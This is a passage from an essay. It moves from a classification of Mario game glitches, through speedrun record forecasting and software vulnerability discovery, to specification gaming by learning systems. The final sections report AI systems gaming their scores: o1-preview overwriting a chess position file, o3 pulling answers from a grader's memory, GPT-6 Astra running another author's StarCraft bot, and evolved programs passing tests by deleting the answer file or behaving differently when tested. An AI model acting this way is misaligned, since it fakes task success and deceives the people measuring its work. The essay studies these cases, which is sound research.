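"Correct but surprising behavior" is hard to fit into any classification by programming error because it involves no error. In some levels of *Super Mario Bros. 3*, the screen scrolls by itself, and a player who runs too far ahead can enter a pipe before the screen catches up. Mario then loses a life inside the pipe. Forward and colleagues consider the penalty fair and only its timing odd. The same category includes a secret ending that the designers left in a level where no player can reach it. It also includes the unlimited coins that Mario can collect in *Super Mario 64* by destroying the boss Bowser's fire, because a program that repeatedly applies a rule turning fire into coins is working correctly.

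Forward and colleagues compare such cases to usability problems, in which software works as its programmer intended but surprises its users. The CWE mostly leaves out usability problems. The researchers mention the argument that the fault then lies in the users' expectations or in the manual, but they find it unsatisfying, since players list these glitches precisely because the game behaves strangely.

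Backus also distinguishes between two words that most players use interchangeably. For her, a bug is an error in the software, while a glitch can occur when all of the game's systems are working as intended. She describes players of *Call of Duty: Warzone* who had heard that they could put an ammunition crate on a truck and a gun turret on the crate. They got the moving gun they wanted, but the truck sank into the ground and became almost impossible to drive. In her terms, the turret was a glitch that led to a bug. The distinction is hard to apply just by watching the game, because the screen doesn't show which systems are working.

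Finding this kind of behavior requires comparing what the rules produce with what they were meant to produce, because reading the code alone won't reveal it. People recognize specification gaming the same way.

A neighboring code, for improperly handled exceptional conditions, has 29 glitches and is nearly as vague. In one of them, players manipulate the random numbers in *Super Mario 64* so that Yoshi, who waits on the castle roof, steps onto a sloping part of it. When Mario talks to him there, Yoshi may run off the roof, vanish or crash the game. The code shows that the programmers did not prepare for this situation, but it doesn't show what they got wrong. About 18 percent of the glitches have one of these two codes, neither of which identifies a specific mistake.

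### How reliable the causes are

The glitches come from a wiki that players write, so the counts depend on what players have found and thought worth an entry, and on whether editors treat two variants as one glitch or two. Forward and colleagues reproduced all but three of the glitches in the 2D games. They lacked the skill to reproduce the glitches in *Super Mario 64*, so they relied on videos and other players' explanations.

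They also inferred causes without reading the code, which may have led them to misclassify the wall jump. They assigned it to "incorrect behavior order", but TASVideos' account puts the mistake in the check for a block under Mario's feet. If that account is right, "incomplete comparison with missing factors" would fit better, and the glitch would move from time and state to code quality. Because the list has only 32 glitches for *Super Mario Bros.*, reclassifying one shifts the game's percentages by about three points.

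The study at first allowed several codes per glitch, and the death in the pipe had two, but so few glitches needed more than one that the team dropped the extra codes. Some glitches still clearly have more than one cause. The Minus World, for example, depends on both the wall trick and the unchecked lookup, and fixing either would have kept Mario from reaching it on that route.

### Would three games have predicted the fourth?

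Forward and colleagues' table allows a rough test of whether their categories could have predicted anything. They did not run this test, and the figures below are new calculations from their table.

The 122 listed glitches in the three 2D games have 23 different classification codes. A list of those codes made in 1996 would have missed 43 of the 115 glitches in *Super Mario 64*, or 37 percent. The largest missing group is 17 time-of-check to time-of-use errors, such as the glitches with the rabbit and the turtle race.

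The same test can be applied to the earlier games. A list based on *Super Mario Bros.* leaves out 13 of the 54 glitches in *Super Mario Bros. 3*, or 24 percent. A list based on both games leaves out only 2 of the 36 in *Super Mario World*. The list improved while the games stayed similar, but the move to three dimensions brought many glitches it did not cover.

At least part of that jump may come from how the researchers coded the glitches. One author first coded the three 2D games, and another coded *Super Mario 64*. A third merged the results, and the whole team discussed them until they agreed. Because the first two coded different games, nobody knows how often their choices would have matched. They seem to have sometimes used different codes for similar problems. The two codes for faulty synchronization cover 14 glitches, all in the 2D games, while the time-of-check code appears only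 in *Super Mario 64*. If the 17 glitches under the time-of-check code count as foreseen, the list misses 26 of 115, or 23 percent. Seven of those 26 involve values that the game never set at the start, which is close to "improper initialization", a code already on the list. Counting those as foreseen too reduces the misses to 19, or 17 percent.

The reverse test does even worse, with a list based on *Super Mario 64* missing 55 of the 122 glitches in the 2D games, or 45 percent. The list should have covered most of the older glitches if the larger game had only added new kinds of error to the old ones. Either many of the old kinds disappeared, as some of the memory errors apparently did, or the two coders noticed different kinds of error.

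Even when a category is already on the list, its frequency in earlier games can be a poor guide to its frequency in later ones. Badly drawn boundaries cause only 4 of the 122 glitches in the 2D games, compared with 16 of the 115 in *Super Mario 64*. A tester who set priorities by the 2D frequencies would have spent little time on boundary glitches.

Broader categories make more glitches foreseeable. Forward and colleagues looked informally at *Super Mario Maker 2* (2019), which lets players build levels in the style of the 2D games but shares no code with them. Its listed glitches again include characters passing through surfaces and odd interactions with slopes. In the calculation from their table, replacing the 32 codes with the larger groups leaves one unforeseen glitch in *Super Mario 64*, involving a mole that picks a new hole each time Mario defeats it. If Mario defeats it from very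 far away, no hole is suitable, and the game crashes because it doesn't check for this case.

This success required very wide groups. A warning about errors of time and state would have applied to 62 of the 115 glitches, but it would have been unlikely to lead a tester in 1996 to put a rabbit down next to a locked door.

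## How fast exploits are found, and whether the supply runs out

A tester who knows which kinds of glitch to expect still doesn't know how many are left or how long the next one will take to find. A discovery curve, which plots the number or size of new finds against time or search effort, might help. But the curve can level off because the game has few exploits left, or because the searchers have run out of ideas or moved on to another game.

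Speedrunning offers long series of dated results, because the website speedrun.com stores the world records for each game.

### How record improvements shrink

From this site, Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, took every category with at least 50 world records among the 100 most popular games. That gave them 25 categories and 1,731 records. Improvements tend to get smaller as a category ages, and they describe the decline with a formula:

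log(R_t / R_{t+1}) = e^α · t^β

R_t is the t-th record in a category, so t counts records, not days. For small gains, the left side nearly equals the percentage improvement. The number α sets the size of the first improvement, and β sets how quickly later ones shrink. In the model, each category has its own α and β, but these vary around averages shared by all categories, so data from every category help to estimate the values for a category with few records.

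Using only the first ten records in each category, Erdil and Sevilla got an average α of -2.03 and an average β of -1.30. With these values, the first improvement is typically 12 percent, the tenth 0.7 percent, and the fiftieth 0.08 percent. In a game whose first record is one hour, the first improvement would save about seven minutes and the fiftieth about two seconds.

They also fitted the formula to the first 50 records, which gave an α of -2.48 and a β of -0.93.

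| | Fit to the first 10 records | Fit to the first 50 records |
|---|---|---|
| First improvement | 12% | 8% |
| Tenth improvement | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Fiftieth improvement | 0.08% | 0.2% |
| Lowest time the record can approach | About 60% of the first record | No limit above zero |

Someone who had seen only the early records would have expected the gains to run out sooner than they did. By the fiftieth improvement, the first fit is too low by more than half.

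The last row depends on whether β is below -1. If it is, all future improvements add up to a finite amount, and the record approaches a lower limit. Otherwise the formula predicts that the record will fall toward zero, which is impossible in a real game. With the average β of -0.93, the record would still be at about 15 percent of its original value after a million improvements, so the difference matters less than it seems to. The uncertainty range for that average, -1.01 to -0.86, includes -1, so Erdil and Sevilla can't say whether a typical category has a limit. Their sample also favors categories whose records kept improving, since those that stopped at 20 records did not qualify.

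Individual improvements vary a lot in size. In the model, 95 percent of them fall within a range whose upper end is about 54 times its lower end. The tenth improvement is typically 0.7 percent, but anything from 0.1 to 5 percent would be normal.

### What the formula can forecast

To test the formula, Erdil and Sevilla fitted it to the first ten records and predicted the remaining 1,481 improvements. They compared it with the simplest forecast, that the record will not change. The formula missed by 0.59 percent on average and the simple forecast by 0.77 percent, a reduction of almost a quarter. On a measure that squares the misses, and so gives most weight to the largest ones, the formula reduced the error only from 3.33 to 3.20 percent. The formula did better in almost every case, which makes even this small difference statistically significant. But a few very large improvements account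 for most of the squared error, and none of the models they tried predicted those.

They also forecast the record eight weeks ahead, which requires predicting when new records will arrive as well as how big they will be. These forecasts reduced the squared-error measure from 3.99 to 3.17 percent.

A few of the 25 categories have what Erdil and Sevilla call trend breaks, in which slow progress suddenly becomes fast. They left these for future work because there were too few to test a model on, and no category seemed to have two. One large break came in *The Wind Waker*, where Barrier Skip and the shortcuts that followed it cut the record by 67 percent within a month. The fit to the first ten records implies that the total drop a typical category would ever have is about 40 percent. GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario 64 speedrunners find the biggest time save in 20 years* describes a smaller example,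 which came from a trick that players had thought was a joke.

The timing of records also gives evidence about how players find improvements. Suppose that runners made attempts at a constant rate and never improved, so that each attempt was a random draw from the same range of times. If one attempt in ten beat the current record, a new record would take ten attempts on average. About one attempt in twenty would then beat the new record, so the next one would take about twenty. Erdil and Sevilla prove that in the long run the wait grows by a factor of about 2.7 with every record. At that pace, the fiftieth record would take on the order of 10^21 attempts.

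In the real data, the gaps between records stay about the same or grow slowly. Something must therefore be changing, whether runners are practicing, more competitors are joining or runners are learning new tricks. Exponential growth in the number of attempts could explain the steady pace on its own. Erdil and Sevilla are wary of that explanation, because anyone free to choose both the number of attempts and the range of times can make the theory fit any series of records.

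They also applied the formula to results up to November 2021 on machine learning benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. β averaged -0.57 on these benchmarks, so improvements shrank more slowly than in speedrunning. Predicting no change gave a forecasting error of 24 percent, and the formula cut this to 17 percent, a much bigger gain than in speedrunning. But the longest series of benchmark results had only 14 entries, too few to tell whether this formula or an exponential decline fits better.

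### What a record leaves out

An exploit affects a speedrun record only if it saves time, the category's rules allow it, and a person can perform it. Runners also break records without new exploits by getting better at the tricks they already know.

Most progress in *Super Mario Bros.* speedrunning now comes from practice. In Motherboard's *The 33 Year Quest for the Perfect Run of Super Mario Bros*, the former record holder Darbian said that players of less studied games can look for a new route or trick. *Super Mario Bros.* players, he said, were instead trying to fit as many techniques from tool-assisted runs as they could into a single attempt. The Flagpole Glitch, which Motherboard gives as the most significant recent discovery, also came from work on tool-assisted runs. A discovery therefore often improves the human record only some time later, once somebody has learned to perform it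 by hand.

Past predictions about where the Super Mario Bros. speedrun record would stop have been poor. When the speedrunner Kosmic finished the game in 4:55.913, Kotaku Australia's *Speedrunner Achieves 'Impossible' Super Mario Bros. Record Time* described a 4:54 as highly unlikely. According to a GamesRadar+ headline, a later record stood for 490 days before someone beat it by four frames, which left the new record 18 frames from perfection.

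In 2026, runners closed most of that gap. On June 2, a Brazilian player called LeKukie finished in 4:54.365, six frames from the theoretical best. *Super Mario Bros. Speedrunners Are 0.1 Seconds Away From Perfection* (Walker, 2026) reports that the run required changes of direction on single frames, and that LeKukie had developed new ways of holding the controller and flicking the buttons. On August 14, his rival Niftski got to within four frames with a time of 4:54.332, according to TechSpot's *We're just four frames away from the perfect Super Mario Bros. speedrun* (2026). Over the Halloween weekend, Niftski reached 4:54.299, two frames from the theoretical best, or about 0.01 percent of the run (Velasco, *Super Mario Speedrunner In Full Cosplay Comes 2 Frames Shy*, 2026).

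The theoretical best comes from the fastest tool-assisted inputs anyone has built so far, so a new trick could lower it. TechSpot's writer suspected that hoping for one was wishful thinking.

Yet in April of the same year, players had announced arbitrary code execution in the disk version of this game. The most persistent of them had begun the search believing it would fail. The discovery did not lower the record. According to HotHardware, the fastest way to finish the game with it takes 5 minutes and 15 seconds, about 20 seconds longer than a record run, and the community would put a run that used it in a separate category anyway.

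One game thus had both a record within a few frames of its apparent limit and an exploit that lets players visit any level or rewrite the program as it runs. Anyone who used the record to judge how much was left to find would have missed the exploit. When a record stops improving, players have stopped finding faster ways to finish, but those are a small part of what they can discover about a game.

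### Why rare faults last so long

Software engineers can reason more directly about what remains by starting from the faults and asking how long each is likely to stay hidden.

Suppose that a fault shows itself at random, on average λ times per hour of use. The chance that nobody has seen it after t hours is e^(-λt). Multiplying this by λ gives the fault's expected contribution to the rate of new failures at that moment:

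λ · e^(-λt)

A frequent fault contributes almost nothing by then, because somebody has very probably found and repaired it. An extremely rare fault also contributes almost nothing, because it hardly ever shows itself. The contribution is largest when λ equals 1/t, meaning that people would expect to have met the fault once in the time they have spent so far. It is then 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718. If the program started with N faults, the rate of new failures can therefore be at most

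N / (e·t)

*Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, by Bishop and Bloomfield, extends this worst-case bound into a prediction of how long a program will run without failing. For a program with 100 faults and 10,000 hours of use, the bound is 0.0037 failures per hour, or one new failure every 272 hours. Doubling the hours of use doubles the interval to 544 hours. After a million hours, the interval is about 27,000 hours, or three years of continuous use, but the bound on the failure rate never reaches zero.

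The bound can be calculated without knowing how common each fault is. However, it requires an estimate of how many faults the program started with, and it assumes that programmers repair each fault correctly as soon as it appears. Players can't repair a cartridge, so in a game the formula applies to the first sighting of each glitch. The bound is also pessimistic, because it treats every fault as if it had the most troublesome frequency.

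In practice, some faults cause failures much more often than others. Earlier research suggests that the logarithms of the failure rates follow a bell curve, which spreads the rates over many orders of magnitude. Bishop and Bloomfield assume this distribution in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* and get a less pessimistic bound.

When some glitches are much rarer than others, discovery slows as players find the common ones. In a simplified case, a game has ten glitches that each appear about once in 100 hours of play, ten that each appear about once in 1,000 hours, ten that each appear about once in 10,000 hours, and so on. Players will find roughly ten new glitches between hour 100 and hour 1,000, another ten by hour 10,000, and another ten by hour 100,000. Each batch takes ten times as much play as the previous one.

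The rate at which glitches are found over the years can vary greatly with how much people play. If the number of players stays the same, discoveries slow down and the game seems almost exhausted, although as many rare glitches remain as before. If the total time spent on the game grows tenfold every five years, players find ten glitches every five years, and the supply seems endless. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how much time players spent looking for tricks, which speedrun records don't include.

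Whether the rare faults ever run out matters less to ordinary users. In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM modeled the problems that design errors cause for customers and found that most of the benefit of preventive repairs came from removing a relatively small number of frequent faults, which turn up early. He thought that once a program had been in use for hundreds of months, a typical customer should wait for a problem before installing a repair, partly because repairs can introduce new errors.

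According to *Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software*, testing typically finds only a small fraction of a program's errors, and the rest can together cause failures at a significant rate even though each is unlikely to cause one. Speedrunners also look for the conditions that trigger a rare fault, so its frequency in ordinary play is a poor guide to how often they can use it.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

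Researchers can estimate the chance of finding a new fault in a program without knowing how many faults it has. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a naturalist has caught 1,000 butterflies, and 20 species appear only once among them. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species is 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent.

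To see why, we can remove one butterfly at random from the collection and check whether its species is among the other 999. It will be missing only if that butterfly was the sole member of its species, which is true of 20 of the 1,000. The next butterfly caught should have about the same chance of belonging to a new species. The computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied this reasoning to fuzzers, treating a program's behaviors as species.

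The estimate can also be applied to Debian, a free operating system made up of thousands of separate software packages. *M-STAR* (Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues, 2018) counted 10,747 vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could exploit, reported in Debian from 2001 to 2016. Of the packages with any reported vulnerability, 540 had exactly one and 619 had more. If packages are treated as species, the chance that the next vulnerability would be in a package with no earlier report is 540 divided by 10,747, or 5 percent. This figure is rough because the method assumes that the set of packages stays the same, and Debian grew several times larger in those years.

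The usual lists of video game glitches can't be used for this estimate, which depends on how often each glitch has turned up. A wiki lists a glitch once whether one player has seen it or a million have. An automated tester could count each occurrence, but the estimate would still apply only to more searching of the same kind. It also wouldn't predict how serious the next find might be, because a memory write that lets players take over a console and one that garbles a tile would each count as one species.

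### Does ordinary software run out of flaws?

Security researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether vulnerabilities run out, because the answer affects whether repairs are worthwhile. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) traces the question to the security expert Dan Geer. Repairing a vulnerability leaves attackers with noticeably fewer to use if vulnerabilities are sparse, but is "essentially irrelevant to security" if they are dense.

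Eric Rescorla studied Apache and IIS, two widely used programs for running websites. According to Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, he modeled the discovery of vulnerabilities as roughly linear over time and concluded that finding and fixing them might not improve security much. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter followed OpenBSD, an operating system, through 15 releases over seven and a half years. They found that people reported significantly fewer of the vulnerabilities present at the start of that period as time passed. The decline was slow, and half of these vulnerabilities survived for at least 2.6 years.

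These results are compatible, because a shrinking supply and a growing number of searchers can together produce a straight line over calendar time, as in the example of the glitches found every five years. Ozment and Schechter's approach fits an old game more closely, because it separates the original code from later additions. But fewer reports could also mean that people had become less interested in the older code.

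Nguyen and Massacci (2013), in *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, compared eight formulas for the number of vulnerabilities found over time, using data from 30 major releases of four web browsers. A straight line gave the best predictions during the first year after a release. In the second and third years, the best predictions came from an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a final total. They rejected Rescorla's quadratic formula because it fitted the data so poorly.

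The leveling off may reflect depletion, but searchers may also have turned to the next release of the browser. Nguyen and Massacci also show that the results depend on how flaws are counted, which is a problem for glitch lists too. Mozilla, the developer of Firefox, described a flaw in one security notice and three bug reports, and the American government's vulnerability database gave it three entries. Combining several versions of Firefox into one series produced a trend that none of the individual versions had.

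Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerability reports in Debian rose over the years, with no sign of a decline. The number per affected package rose too, so the growth in Debian's software doesn't fully explain the increase. The Linux kernel, the core of the system, had 1,303 vulnerabilities, about 12 percent of the total. The researchers compared the search for vulnerabilities to scratching the tip off an iceberg, which then rises a little. Their figures don't separate old code from new, so some of the increase may come from flaws that programmers had recently added.

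Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos say they have settled the matter by proving that one program can contain infinitely many vulnerabilities. Their 622-line program begins with 11 deliberate flaws and writes a new component with five more every time it runs, so after k runs there are 11 + 5k flaws, with no upper limit. They consider the objection that flaws generated on purpose are no guide to the ones programmers make by accident, and reply that the proof concerns only whether an infinite set of vulnerabilities exists. But Geer's two possibilities concern how many flaws are left in the programs people actually use, and on that question the objection seems right to me.

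*Super Mario Bros.* has been the same 40 KB since 1985, so it contains a finite number of programming mistakes, and no repair or update adds more. But players could find every mistake in a game and still have exploits left to discover, because a single mistake can be used in several ways. In *Super Mario World*, one wrongly set flag on Chargin' Chuck led to several different credits warps.

### When a new kind of searcher arrives

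All these estimates assume that people keep using or searching the program in the same way. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, says one of the main problems with reliability testing is that a result holds only for a particular pattern of use. He proposes adjusting the worst-case bound according to how much more or less often the new users run each part of the code.

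A new searcher who works ten times as fast but finds faults in the same order only speeds up progress along the old discovery curve. The curve starts again if faults that were rare for the old searchers are common for the new one. For example, a glitch that appears once in a million hours of play has a 99 percent chance of going unseen in the first 10,000 hours, but someone reading the game's code may spot it as easily as a glitch that players see every day.

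*Ocarina of Time* players started finding new exploits quickly again once they had tools for examining the game's memory, which let them make use of a kind of odd behavior they had ignored for years.

AI systems may now be doing this to ordinary software. In July 2026, the network programmer Glenn Fiedler ran Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, on networking libraries he had written, which many games use. Fiedler had been a firm AI skeptic and had told game developers to avoid it. According to *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities* (Takahashi, 2026), the tool found serious security flaws in ten-year-old code that he had thought completely secure. He worked through the first night and kept going until he had fixed them with the tool's help.

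The code was old, so the flaws had probably been there for years, and the change was in how someone looked for them. The new method may have restarted the discovery curve, or it may have sped up the search along the old one, since a human expert paid to spend weeks on the same libraries might have found the same flaws. Fiedler's experience is a single case and doesn't show how fast flaws are found in software generally.

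The overlap between the flaws people find and those AI systems find would help tell these explanations apart. Suppose people have found 100 flaws in a program, and an AI system working independently finds 50. If 40 of the 50 were already known, people had found about 80 percent of what the system can find, which suggests a total of about 125. If only 10 were already known, people had found about 20 percent, which suggests a total closer to 500. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

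The method underestimates the total when both searchers favor the same easy flaws, and it misses any flaw that neither can find. The AI system must also search without knowing the earlier finds. This is hard to arrange for a famous game, because players have described its glitches in detail online and a language model may have learned about them in training. Code that few people have written about, such as an obscure game or a company's private software, would make a better test.

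## Learning programs that exploit their tasks, from arcade games to coding agents

Glenn Fiedler used his AI tool to look for flaws. Other AI systems have exploited flaws that nobody asked them to find, because doing so raised the score their developers had set as the goal. A system can do this without recognizing the flaw as a flaw, because during training it varies its behavior and keeps whatever scores well.

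### How a score selects behavior

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, taught neural networks to play eight Atari games with an evolution strategy, a simple method from the 1970s. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, about 1.7 million in this case. The network receives four recent pictures from the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 gray pixels, and picks a joystick movement. Training starts from random numbers and repeats four steps:

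1. Make 798 copies of the network and add a small random change to every number in each copy.
2. Let each copy play the game and note its score.
3. Rank the copies by score and keep the changes from the best 50.
4. Add a weighted average of those changes to the original network.

As a formula, the last step is

θ_new = θ + σ · (w_1·ε_1 + w_2·ε_2 + … + w_50·ε_50)

Here θ stands for the network's numbers, σ sets the size of the changes, and ε_1 is the random change in the best copy, ε_2 the one in the second best, and so on. The weights w favor the better copies, with the best getting about 8 percent of the total and the fiftieth about 0.02 percent. The score affects only the ranking, and the formula has no term for what the game's designers wanted. A copy that gains points from a bug therefore gets the same weight as one that reaches the same rank through skill.

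Reinforcement learning, the more common way to train game-playing programs, usually adjusts the network many times during a game, making actions more likely if a reward followed them. The reward is also its only measure of how well the program is playing.

Both methods have trouble learning behavior that raises the score only later, because training tends to discard a change that doesn't raise it right away. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, most of the evolved networks settled near the bottom of the sea, fired at whatever passed, and never learned to surface for oxygen.

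### A bug in *Q\*bert*

In *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their color while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained a network on the game three times, each time using 400 processors for ten hours, and saw two strange strategies.

In one case, the network collected some points and then, instead of finishing the level, waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died too, which earned enough points for an extra life, and the network then repeated the process. The game's code worked as written, so the flaw was in the scoring, which gave the network more for killing the enemy than it lost by dying. The researchers had also let each attempt continue after a death so that networks could learn strategies that span several lives.

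The other strategy used a bug in the game. The network finished the first level and then hopped from cube to cube in what looked like a random pattern. The second level did not start. The cubes began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before the researchers' time limit ended the game. They did not know why this happened.

The network could not trigger the bug reliably. In 30 test games that differed only in a short random wait at the start, it scored low in 22. It averaged 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050, while the networks from the other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The evolution strategy can only favor networks that happen to trigger the bug more often, whereas a speedrunner who had seen the blinking cubes would have tried to work out which hop caused it.

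### A race that nobody has to finish

In *CoastRunners*, players race motorboats and earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained to maximize those points, which the researchers assumed would lead it to race well. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way. The program still scored 20 percent more than human players on average, and more than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

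Here too, the game awarded points for targets as its designers intended. The mistake was to treat those points as a measure of racing performance.

DeepMind (2020) tells the story differently. In its version, the agent got a shaping reward for hitting the targets, meaning an extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. OpenAI's first-hand account mentions no added reward, only the game's own points. DeepMind's general warning still applies, because a reward for intermediate steps can change which behavior is best unless it is "potential-based". Such a reward has the form

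γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the old state, s′ is the new one, Φ is a number that rates each state, and γ is a factor of at most 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose that Φ is the boat's distance along the course in meters and γ is 1. Moving from 300 to 340 earns 40 points, and drifting back to 300 loses them again, so a full circle earns nothing. Targets that keep reappearing pay on every lap.

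OpenAI suggested other remedies, such as having the program imitate human players or asking people to rate its attempts. It also considered inferring a sensible goal from many similar games, since nearly all racing games are about finishing the race. That could also fail, because a program trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road hardly matters, even where the stakes are higher.

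### Through the walls in *Sonic*

A better reward does not protect against bugs in the game itself. In 2018, OpenAI built a test for learning programs from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018) explains that levels in the same zone share textures and objects but differ in layout. Researchers can therefore train a program on some levels and test it on new ones.

The reward depended on how far to the right Sonic had come since the start of the level. Moving left lost points, so a program could gain nothing by circling. But *Retro Contest: Results* (2018), OpenAI's report on a competition that used this test, describes a program that learned to slip through the walls of a level and keep moving right.

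This flaw was in how the game handled collisions. The reward measured progress correctly, and a speedrunner would have welcomed the same discovery. The trick was a problem only because the researchers wanted to measure how well a program could apply what it had learned to an unfamiliar level.

### Physics exploits in hide-and-seek

Researchers who write their own game can also leave exploitable flaws in it. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. Agents could lock objects to prevent the other team from moving them.

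The teams developed new strategies in response to each other. The hiders built shelters from boxes, the seekers used ramps to climb in, and the hiders began locking the ramps beforehand. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after about 380 million games, the seekers began climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter.

Box surfing, as the researchers called it, was possible because the simulator applied a force to move an agent whether or not the agent was standing on the floor. An agent on top of a box could therefore hold on to the box and move with it. The hiders eventually countered by locking every box they were not using.

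Other exploits came from how the simulator handled contact between objects. Hiders forced ramps out of the play area, and seekers could launch themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. Simulators often let objects overlap slightly and then push them apart, much as *Super Mario Bros.* does with Mario and walls.

In these cases the reward was sound, since a seeker that reaches the hiders on a moving box has found them. In rare cases, though, hiders exploited a gap in the reward by taking a box and running away with it, until the researchers added a penalty for leaving the play area.

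### Stories from digital evolution

Researchers saw such surprises before modern reinforcement learning, but mostly passed them on by word of mouth. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects first-hand accounts from dozens of people.

In one case, the software engineer Robert Feldt had a program evolve designs for a simulated braking system that catches aircraft with a cable as they land. The goal was to put as little stress as possible on the plane and its pilot. Some designs got perfect scores by braking so violently that the force was too large for the computer to store, so the simulator recorded it as zero. The same kind of flaw turned 999 lives into "M25" in *Super Mario 64*.

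In another case, students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by making moves extremely far from all earlier moves. Its opponents tried to set aside enough memory for a board that large, ran out and crashed. The exploit relied on a weakness in the opponents' code and on a rule that a program lost if it crashed.

Lehman and colleagues also describe software that repairs bugs by evolving changes to a program until it passes a set of tests. The tests for a faulty sorting program checked whether its output was in order. One evolved repair always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list is never out of order. In a different experiment, the tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. One evolved program deleted that file, after which a program could get a perfect score by producing nothing.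 Both flaws were in the scoring, and coding agents now face tests of the same type.

The biologist Charles Ofria wanted to remove every mutation that made a population of self-copying programs copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and killed those that copied too fast, but the copying rate in the main population still rose. His test had selected for programs that stopped copying themselves when they received the test environment's inputs but copied quickly in the main population.

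These are stories that researchers found worth retelling. They show what kinds of exploit can occur but not how often, because nobody counted the uneventful experiments.

### Agents that can read the task

The network that played *Q\*bert* could only move a joystick. A language model working as an agent can run commands, open files and sometimes search the web, and it may be able to read the program that grades its work. It can also reason its way to an exploit and use it on the first attempt, without having been rewarded for it on that task.

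In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research asked language models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player. The models entered their moves through a command line on the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 percent of its games and won 6 percent of all its games that way, for instance by overwriting the file that stored the position of the pieces. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11 percent. The researchers had left the game state open to editing, and a model that knows how chess programs store a position can exploit that even when the rules of chess and the engine have no flaw.

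The StarCraft incident of October 2026 required no tampering with the game. StarSkirmish is a fan-made arena in which language models compete at *StarCraft: Brood War*, a strategy game from 1998. Kotzer (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* that each model has an hour to write a bot, a program that plays the game on its own. The game has three sides, but all the bots play the same one, on one of three maps. Some of their opponents are bots that people wrote.

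On October 2, GPT-6 Astra's bot was doing badly. The model then downloaded Stardust, one of the best bots, created by Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen in 2020, and ran it instead of its own. The organizer, Kai McPheeters, said he was rolling back the model's code so that it would not be "contaminated", and he let it continue. A few hours later, he wrote that it could now beat top-tier bots. But two days later, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026), he asked whether Astra could avoid a record of 0 wins and 1,000 losses, and then reported that it could not.

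The model's task was to win, its own bot was losing, and a much better one was available. Those facts can explain the switch without frustration, the motive given in both headlines. The word "frustration" came from a spectator's post.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) describes a debate over whether this was cheating or problem-solving. StarCraft ran correctly, and any game that Stardust won would have been a real win. The organizer was measuring how well each model could write a bot, and he wrongly assumed that the bot playing was the model's own work. The weak point was in the boundaries of the task rather than in the game, the score or a simulator, so a network that could only operate a joystick could not have found it.

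PC Gamer, in a passage quoted by Slashdot, misleadingly places the incident in a history of "deceitful models" that goes back to the program that exploited glitches in *Sonic*. That program pressed buttons and had no way to represent what anyone believed about its play. A language model can describe the rules it is breaking, so it is at least reasonable to ask whether it knew it was breaking them.

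### Counts from coding tasks

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how often OpenAI's model o3 cheated on two sets of programming tasks. The model cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30 percent) on tasks that involve improving AI research code, and in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 percent) on a broader collection of software tasks.

METR suspects that the difference arose partly because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the first set. In one run, o3 was supposed to speed up a calculation, but it searched the running grader's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned that. When METR later asked o3 whether behavior like this matched what the user wanted, it answered no all ten times. These answers clearly distinguish o3 from the *Q\*bert* network. They don't prove that o3 considered the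 user's wishes while it was cheating, because a model may be able to judge an action correctly when asked but not make that judgment while working.

Counts like these depend on someone deciding what was a cheat. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini avoided this in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) by taking programming problems and changing their tests to contradict the written instructions. They either altered the expected result of one test or added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the models to follow the instructions if the tests and instructions disagreed. A solution that passes must therefore have violated the instructions, whether it edits the tests or treats the tested inputs as special cases.

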